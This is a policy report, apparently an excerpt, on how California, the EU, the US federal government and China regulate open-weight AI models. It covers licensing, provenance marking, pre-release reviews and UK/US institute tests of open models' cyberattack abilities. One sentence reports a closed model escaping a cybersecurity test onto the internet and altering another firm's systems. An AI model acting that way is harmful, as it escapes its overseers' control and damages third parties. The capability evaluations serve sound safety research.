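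- **The systems are not open source.** Widely used AI products are thin interfaces to secret software on a company's servers, and GitHub had not named one open system that the law would obstruct.
- **Permissive licences allow extra terms.** A company that redistributes software under the MIT or BSD licence can add the condition that California requires.
- **Copyleft licences already allow for conflicts.** These licences, such as the GPL, require people to share their own versions on the same terms. The GPL ends when someone violates it, and a person who cannot obey both the GPL and another legal obligation must stop distributing the software.

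The first objection is about chatbots and coding assistants, but SB 1000 mainly concerns image, video and audio generators, and people download many of those. Black Forest Labs published FLUX.1 [schnell], an image model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright grant as irrevocable. The model would fail the Open Source Initiative's test, because the company released only the weights and the code for running them, but the conflict comes from the licence and exists either way.

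Kühn is right that developers can add terms to new releases, but those terms don't apply to copies that people already hold under the old ones. And if a publisher can end a licence because of a user's changes, the licence no longer gives users the security the coalition wanted to protect. Kühn's account of the GPL is also correct, and it shows that "irrevocable" was too sweeping a description of open-source licences. But when a licence conflicts with California's law, Kühn's solution is for everyone in the chain to stop distributing the model, which preserves the licence but ends the open release.

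WITNESS sided with the Conservancy. In a letter of 17 August, it asked Becker to keep licence termination as drafted and called it "the only tool available" against a licensee who removes the disclosures. WITNESS overlooked the effect of removing the user floor, but its claim was true for one kind of user. An advertising agency that runs a modified generator on its own computers and publishes only the pictures is not a covered provider, because its system is not publicly accessible, so only the rules on licensees can apply to it.

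### The final text

On 21 August, four days after WITNESS's letter, the Assembly amended the clause. The table follows the versions that CalMatters (2026) reproduces.

| Version | When granting a licence, the provider must | If it knows that a licensee's changes broke the rules, it must | Provider's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Require the licensee to keep the marking ability | Revoke the licence | 96 hours |
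| SB 1000, February and March 2026 | Require the licensee to ensure that the system includes provenance data | Revoke the licence | 48 hours |
| SB 1000, 9 June | Require compliance and reserve the right to end the licence | End the licensee's authorisation | 72 hours |
| SB 1000, 21 August and final | Tell the licensee about its legal duties | End the authorisation or send a notice | 72 hours |

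A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to make the system comply or stop using and distributing it, including any copies. The licensee must also report to the provider which it did. If the provider receives no report, or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes this as replacing the old revocation framework.

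Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a known licensee has removed the marks. The developer must act by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it sends a notice at that deadline, the licensee has until 9 a.m. the following Monday, a week after the discovery. The law sets no deadline for the developer's report to the Attorney General.

The amendment met the coalition's main demand. A developer can now publish a model under an unchanged Apache licence, put a sentence about California's law on the download page and never revoke anything. The text goes further than the letter in that documentation is not enough once the developer knows of a violation by someone it can identify. This is a small burden because developers do not have to look for violations, and it fits Slater's principle that duties should depend on what an actor actually knows and controls.

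The industry association TechNet had also pushed for this change. In June it complained that the bill made developers police their customers, and asked for duties that applied to licensees directly. An analysis for the Assembly's vote attributes the new procedure to "common digital licensing practices" without naming any group. The Assembly passed the amended bill 72 to 0 and the Senate agreed 40 to 0. SB 1000 took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September, about two months after the old revocation rule had come into force.

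The new procedure will rarely apply to open models. Most people download weights anonymously, so the developer does not know whom to notify. Some upload modified versions to a hosting platform under an account name, but the law does not specify whether an account name makes a person "identifiable".

The final text also deleted a clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. A licensee who ignores a notice appears to face the ordinary $5,000 penalty instead.

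### A hobbyist's image model

A hobbyist might download an image model under the Apache licence, train it further on several hundred scanned watercolours and post the new weights for anyone to download. The hobbyist would have had no duties as a provider under SB 942 unless the model had a million monthly users. SB 1000 very probably makes the hobbyist a covered provider from the first day, even if only fifty people download the model and none of them pays.

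The hobbyist is now the covered provider, so keeping the original developer's marks is not enough. The disclosure must contain the hobbyist's name, the new system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier for the content. A hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym would apparently have to put a name into every picture that other people make with the model.

The hobbyist also has to offer a free tool that checks whether a picture came from the model. The June amendments made this much easier by letting providers send users to someone else's tool, if it can read the model's disclosures and users can find it through the system's interface. Model weights have no interface, so a link on the download page is probably the nearest equivalent. The hobbyist must collect feedback on how well the tool works and tell downloaders what duties they have.

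SB 1000 requires latent disclosures only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and it is not clear how much this excuses. Weights alone do not add a record to a picture, because the program that runs them writes the file. A hobbyist who releases weights could feasibly publish such a program with the marking step switched on, but could not make other people use it. A court should accept this as enough, because the law requires the disclosure itself to be hard to remove, not the step that adds it. The law also has separate rules for licensees who modify a system, which would have little purpose if publishing modifiable weights were itself a violation.

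Someone who retrains a model and keeps it private has no duties as a provider, because the system is not publicly accessible. The disclosure duty does not cover text, so someone who retrains and publishes a language model that only writes text does not have to mark its output.

Public lawyers have little reason to sue the watercolour enthusiast, but if they do, she or he has no exemption to rely on. The law exempts video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. When Disability Rights California asked for an exemption for assistive audio, Becker first resisted because dishonest developers might claim it. The final law includes the exemption and sets a penalty of $50,000 a day for falsely claiming it. The legislature could have treated noncommercial developers the same way.

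Restoring a minimum number of users would be a poor solution, because one person can publish an unmarked version of a popular generator and others can spread it. The Assembly committee describes websites and apps that use open-source models to produce fake nude pictures of schoolchildren, many of which have far fewer than a million users. A better rule would prohibit anyone from publishing a version with the marking removed, but exempt small noncommercial developers from having to provide a tool and add their names.

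### Whether the hosting duty changed

SB 1000 did not change AB 853's sentence on hosting platforms, and it copied the faulty definition. The platforms' duty still begins on 1 January 2027. But that sentence refers to disclosures under the section on covered providers, and SB 1000 greatly expanded who counts as one.

The minimum user threshold no longer exempts publicly available image models, so platforms can no longer rely on it to argue that hosting a small developer's model without disclosures is lawful. The duty now covers the hobbyist's watercolour model and thousands of similar ones.

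The word "knowingly" is the platforms' main protection. A site that hosts a million models does not know how each one marks its output, and the law does not require it to find out. A complaint about a particular model would give the platform that knowledge, as would a download page that advertises unmarked pictures. It is less clear whether a platform "knows" that a famous older model leaves its output unmarked just because this is common knowledge. SB 1000's statement that monitoring is not required applies only to covered providers and their licensees, so platforms cannot rely on it.

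AB 853 has no exemption for models that were already online before 2027. If a student published an image model in 2023 and has since lost interest, there may be nobody willing to add marks to it. A cautious platform could remove such models, block downloads from California or ask uploaders to confirm that their models comply. Asking uploaders would be the least burdensome option, but abandoned models have nobody to reply to the request.

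### Article 50 and the EU's code

The EU also requires marks from open systems, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the cost and the state of the art. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market a few more months. California had postponed its own law to the same August date.

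Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers text, which California's disclosure duty leaves out. But it is narrower than California's duty in that it applies to providers of systems, not to people who publish only a model. If a developer posts an image model's weights and a company builds an app on them, the company must mark the app's pictures. According to the Act's preamble, the developer can build marking into the model to help companies comply, but Article 50 does not require this.

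Under the first draft of the Commission's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, from December 2025, signatories who release open weights were to encode marking in the weights during training. This would have helped small companies that build on a model, and users could not have avoided the marks just by running a different program. But it would have been expensive for developers, who would have had to plan for it before training, and further training could still have removed the marks.

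By June 2026, the coalition was citing the code as a model for California. According to GitHub's summary, the code recognises the "distinct nature of the open source ecosystem" and accepts notice to downstream users in the documentation. This is a much lighter request than the one in the first draft. But GitHub was arguing for a lenient rule, and its summary concerns a developer's responsibilities when other people change its model, which is a separate question from whether the developer should build marks into its own weights.

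The two systems ended up similar on that first point, since California's final text also starts with a notice to whoever receives the model. But California also requires developers to act when they know of a violation. China's labelling rules place the duty on whoever runs the online service, so they require even less of a developer who only publishes weights.

The EU is more lenient toward hobbyists than California is. The AI Act applies to systems and models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who posts a model that generates watercolours for free, with no business behind it, would probably not have to mark its images as AI-generated. A company that puts the same model into a paid app would have to mark them or risk a fine.

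## US federal exemptions for open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so federal policy on open weights has come from presidents and government departments. Their exemptions are easier to change than those in a statute, and harder to examine. One was in an export rule that the next administration abandoned, and another is in a testing programme whose terms the White House has kept private.

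### The Commerce Department's report, July 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. A summary page, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, opposes restrictions "at this time" but keeps them as a future option.

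NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that already posed by closed models, smaller models and other technology. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Restrictions would hinder safety research, could drive talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters added that the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights.

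A government that waits for evidence may learn that a model is dangerous only after the developer has published it. NTIA acknowledged this and proposed watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first. It called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". This approach works only if someone tests the closed models and is ready to act, and NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

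An appendix to NTIA's report gives an example of how officials might decide, based on how much education a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. It suggests restricting that class of models if an average person could build the weapon, even if the materials had to come from a heavily regulated supplier, and doing nothing if the same materials would require a specialised doctorate to use. NTIA offered this only as an illustration, but it deals directly with what a model enables people to do, which training compute measures poorly.

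NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for deciding which powerful models need testing before developers publish their weights, with public results where possible. It opposed restricting open weights for the time being but did not propose exempting open-weight models from tests.

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration added an exemption for open weights to export law, which restricts the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The rule of 13 January 2025 controlled advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of certain closed models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to much of the world if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the rule did not apply to published weights.

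Oddly, the exemption meant that a company would have needed a licence to send its best model to one laboratory in Dubai, but not to put the same weights on a public website where that laboratory and everyone else could download them. The exemption had little effect at the time because the largest well-known open models had used less than half the threshold compute, but it would have mattered more as open models grew.

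Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. After that, neither closed nor open weights were subject to these controls in practice.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that offers developers a government review of their models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted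 partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

An earlier draft had a 90-day review period. The Washington Times (2026) mentions reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, opposed the draft. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

The order's procedure suits open weights, although the order does not mention them. Nobody can cut off attackers' access to published weights, so defenders can get a head start only in the weeks before release.

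The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. No developer has to take part, whether its models are open or closed.

### What is known about the August framework

White House officials previewed the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. They did not publish it, so the public knows about its exemption only from press accounts, mostly with unnamed sources. Three people told POLITICO that the review would focus on top models from US developers and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by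 US companies. Officials told the companies that the framework might cover open models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

These reports do not define "open-weight model". The EU does not exempt models whose licences bar commercial use or restrict large users, but licence terms may not matter under the American framework. It is also unclear what happens when a company sells access to a model for a few months before publishing the weights.

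Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models were not yet as capable as the top American ones. That is a poor reason for an exemption, because the cyber threshold would already exclude any model with modest abilities. Exempting open-weight models would affect only those that cross the threshold, which are the ones that most need testing. The EU's AI Act instead withdraws its open-source exemption from models in the highest risk class.

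Because the review is voluntary, the exemption does not remove any legal duty. But it means the government may not see a capable open model before everyone else does, and hospitals and banks may get no time to prepare.

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying they expected the framework to change. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. On 9 September, 28 groups sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar warning that the government may be deciding who gets a head start.

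Open developers need protection even from a review that exempts them. The companies at the August meeting got a preview, but a small laboratory cannot find out how the government defines an open model or prepare for officials to end the exemption.

### Who wanted open models left alone

On 24 July, eleven days before that meeting, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies issued their letter supporting open weights. It began with 25 signers, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The final list includes Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Anthropic.

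Officials suspected Chinese developers of training their open models on the output of American ones without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. The same worry about China gave American open developers an argument for lenient treatment, since businesses that stop using Chinese models need replacements. The American alternatives were weaker. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on an index of general ability, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9.

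Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not support skipping a 30-day review, because the review would let some defenders use the model before any attacker could.

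The letter does not ask for an exemption from government testing or mention the framework. It also praises open models partly because outsiders can test them rigorously, so it is weak evidence that its signers wanted such an exemption.

The evidence about Nvidia is somewhat better. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before officials previewed the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption came partly from a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The timing of the meetings fits that account, but Mitchell, who reported them, does not say what Huang requested. Nvidia would benefit from more open models even if it published none, because companies that run models themselves need chips.

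### The case against the exemption

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models but wants them included in the review, arguing that publishing weights is a business decision and does not make a model safer. The main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, that would keep the model out of the review, although the same model could be reviewed if it stayed closed.

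People often argue that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning the model or distilling it into a new one. This answer understates the difference, because a company that hosts its model can refuse harmful fine-tuning or close the account of someone who is copying it.

The reply fails because the June order calls for a test of what a model can do in a cyberattack, and removing safeguards does not reduce that ability. Testers can remove the safeguards before measuring it. The test is therefore as informative for an open model as for a closed one, and the result is more urgent for an open model.

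MacCarthy also wants Congress to make reviews mandatory and to ban models that fail. Opponents object that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since everyone else could download the weights abroad. MacCarthy responds that most people depend on hosting platforms and cloud companies, which American law can regulate. This is convincing for the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines, but much less so for a small model that fits on a laptop.

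### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

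These deadlines apply whether or not a company publishes its weights. The accord applies to companies, while the August framework reportedly sorts models by how their developers release them. An auditor at Meta or Nvidia could therefore examine how the company tests an open model that the government's review leaves out. The standards due in January will determine whether auditors have to do this at all, and whether they have to do it before a release.

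All the signers except Anthropic had also backed the July letter, though xAI did so through SpaceX. Evidently they did not consider outside audits one of the "premature restrictions" they opposed. But the accord does not bind any Chinese developer or startups such as Reflection AI, which also publishes weights.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

Several writers proposed more durable arrangements that autumn. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests a safe harbour from antitrust law, which can penalise competitors for working together. Leading laboratories want permission to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The safe harbour would protect them from antitrust liability for this cooperation if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once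 each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

The schedule addresses the irregular release of American open models, which is a weakness because companies prefer to build on a series of models they can expect to continue. Publishing the weights would also let many cloud companies offer the same model, which would push its price towards the cost of computing.

If a model fails its evaluation and the laboratory keeps its antitrust protection, a company that would rather not publish has little reason to make its model pass. If the laboratory loses the protection, the evaluators will be under pressure to approve the model. The government could reduce both problems by letting the laboratory substitute a less capable model, though developers might then keep using Chinese models.

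The proposal would also leave most of the current exemption in place. A startup that publishes its models anyway and does not plan to cooperate with competitors would not need the safe harbour, so it would not have to undergo an evaluation.

### Export controls at chosen points

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at "the right chokepoints". Three chokepoints seem possible: the developer before release, the platforms that host the weights, and the cloud companies that rent out the chips to run them.

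Controlling access by nationality is hard, even for hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including people living in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

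A hosting platform would have the same problem with downloads. It would have to verify every user, which, according to an article in Just Security, would destroy "the core of open access".

Control before release would be more effective, since the developer still has the only copies. China's export draft of October 2026 would also apply control before release, although it would give most first releases an automatic licence. The drawback for the United States is that such a control would apply only to American developers. According to another article in Just Security, restricting American open models would lead governments, universities and startups elsewhere to build on Chinese ones. This is likely for ordinary models, but it is a weaker objection to holding back the rare model that gives serious help with an attack, at least until a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one.

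Cloud companies are the most practical of the three. They know who pays them, and a large open model needs many chips even if its weights are free. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also favors working through the firms that provide access to models. But a rule on foreign customers would not stop an American from misusing a model at home. Covering that case would require domestic law, such as a duty on cloud companies to act when they learn that a customer is preparing an attack.

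### Licences with free-speech protections

A government could control which model weights developers publish by requiring a licence for each release. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, because they differ from the code that courts have considered. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers in which nobody can read ideas, but researchers publish them so that colleagues can study them, and a court might regard publishing them as part of scientific communication.

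If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which American courts accept only under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to prevent a showing, and to prove its case there. For model weights, this could let a developer publish after a fixed period unless the government persuades a judge that the model is too dangerous.

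The fixed period is feasible, because the June order already expects officials to examine a model within 30 days. Proof in court would be harder, because a developer cannot properly contest a result if the test and threshold are classified. The government would have to disclose some of its evidence, perhaps only to the judge and lawyers with security clearance. These protections would be worth having even if courts decided that weights are not speech, because they would make it harder for officials to delay a release for political reasons.

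A US licensing requirement cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) therefore ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. In 2024, NTIA proposed testing models before release and making the results public where possible. Developers could publish their models whatever the results, so this would raise fewer constitutional problems. The tests would warn defenders about a dangerous model but would not keep it from attackers.

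## Whether open-weight models with dangerous capabilities escaped the rules

An exemption has let a dangerous model through only if the model can help cause mass harm, the exemption freed its developer from a duty, and meeting that duty would have lowered the risk. Government institutes tested several open-weight models in 2026, which made the models' capabilities much easier to judge than a year earlier.

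### From gpt-oss to Kimi K3

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model dangerous. It gave the model a web browser and rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats. It also rewarded the model for succeeding in exercises that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025 that the company had placed below its threshold for high capability. The trained model may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what people could do with open weights.

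That was a fair reason to publish in 2025, but it depended on how capable other models were that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

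Z.AI published GLM-5.2 that June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

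Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In that assessment, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

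The institutes also ran K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

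### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger version of K3. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. The model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the training data and security tasks among the training exercises. The company removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general programming tasks.

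Moonshot then measured the effect of leaving out the security data by having two versions of the model write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Leaving out the data doubled the failure rate, but the model still solved most of the tasks. Excluding hazardous material from training data, which had looked like one of the more durable protections for open weights, may do less in cybersecurity than in biology, because much of the skill probably comes with ordinary programming ability.

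The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 8 December came AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the model with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

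| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus on every machine; attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Similar network with patched machines; attacker starts outside with no passwords | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

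With so few attempts, the small differences between the two models could be chance. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, ten attempts on the first network cost about $420, or $140 for each successful attack. Almost any criminal could afford that, but attacking a real company may be harder, because its staff may notice an intruder and AISI had planted a route through the first two networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every run they completed, so the best closed models are still clearly ahead.

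K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks. AISI tested it as Moonshot supplied it, and CAISI likewise left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place, but anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. An attacker could also train the model further for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so these scores may understate what a well-funded group could achieve.

### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

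GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, against 83.0% for Mythos Preview. But solving exam problems is very different from helping a novice grow a pathogen, and neither result shows whether GLM-5.2 could do that. Testers could find out more by repeating OpenAI's 2025 exercise on the stronger open models of 2026, or by measuring how much further novices get in a laboratory with a model's help.

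### How far open models trail closed ones

Until open models catch up, defenders who can use the best closed models have time to find and fix weaknesses. In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

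Other estimates fall on either side of this range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test of general ability from April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap in cybersecurity using an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the top open model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the shortest estimate, counting the days an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

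These figures are consistent because they concern different models and skills. An open model can be three months behind on programming and office work and twice as far behind on a long cyberattack. The lag also depends on which release date is counted. K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but it was available only as a hosted service for roughly the first twelve days, so users could not get a private copy until nearly five months after Mythos 5.

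AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, while the best open models have become more capable. The closed models' large gains in spring 2026 reached open models that autumn, after the usual delay. AISI expects open models to match the abilities of today's leading closed models during 2027. If so, people could download a model that breaks into networks with no known weaknesses, as GPT-6 Astra already does.

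### The rules that covered Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is a good test of the exemptions because it has the strongest published evidence of a dangerous capability of any open-weight model. Its duties depend partly on its training compute, which Moonshot's launch post does not give. K3 has a mixture-of-experts design with 2.8 trillion parameters. Suppose that 3% of them are active, or 84 billion, and that Moonshot trained the model on 30 trillion tokens:

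6 × (84 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The extra post-training would add to this. On these assumptions, K3.1 Pro is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would have needed about 200 trillion tokens to reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP through initial training alone.

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes K3's licence, which requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, observes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above this figure. Meta's Llama licence already fails the European Commission's test for open-source licences because of a cap that affects only a handful of firms, so K3's should fail too. Willison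 notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

The table assumes that K3.1 Pro has the same licence as K3.

| Rules | Moonshot's duties | What the rules leave out | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary and EU representative; above 10^25 FLOP, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Little on paper, but enforcement against a company in Beijing is difficult | Location |
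| California | Training-data summary under AB 2013 | SB 53's transparency and incident reports | Size |
| California, if the model exceeds 10^26 FLOP | The above, plus SB 53's basic duties | Safety framework and risk summaries, unless revenue exceeds $500 million | Revenue |
| New York, from 2027 | None below 10^26 FLOP; basic duties above it | The same safety duties as in California | Size, then revenue |
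| China's Interim Measures | Content rules, security assessment and registration for the public chatbot | Possibly the publication of weights; hacking ability in any model | Openness, possibly, for the weights; the focus on content for hacking |
| China's export draft | If the model contains listed technology, notice to the government before publication | A real check before release, since the licence is automatic unless the technology is on the prohibited list | Openness |
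| US pre-release review | None | A test of cyber capability up to 30 days before release | Location, openness and the voluntary nature of the review |
| White House accord | None | Internal controls and outside audits | Location and the voluntary nature of the accord |

If Moonshot had kept the weights and only sold access, its duties under the EU AI Act would be the same, and the state laws' thresholds would apply in the same way. China's export draft would not cover foreign customers who used the model through an API, so publishing the weights adds a possible duty. The American review would still exclude the model because its developer is Chinese. Publishing the weights therefore did not free Moonshot from any clear legal duty, unless China's Interim Measures would have covered the release in some other form.

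Openness alone would exempt an American model such as Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from the federal review, although Meta could decline the review anyway. In Europe, openness also exempts gpt-oss-120b from the documentation duties.

Moonshot could still escape the strictest European duties for K3.1 Pro. The Act defines systemic risk by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, so Moonshot could tell the Commission that K3.1 Pro does not match them, and cite GPT-6 Astra's success on the network where K3.1 Pro failed. If the Commission agreed, Moonshot would no longer have to evaluate the model or reduce its risks under the Act, even though the model can break into a small company's network. The documentation duties would remain because of the model's licence, but they would also end if Moonshot switched to Apache 2.0.

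A revenue threshold can exempt a capable developer from a large developer's duties for years. According to CAISI, Z.AI's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because California looks at the previous year's revenue, Z.AI would not have those duties there until 2029, even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before then.

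### Documented misuse

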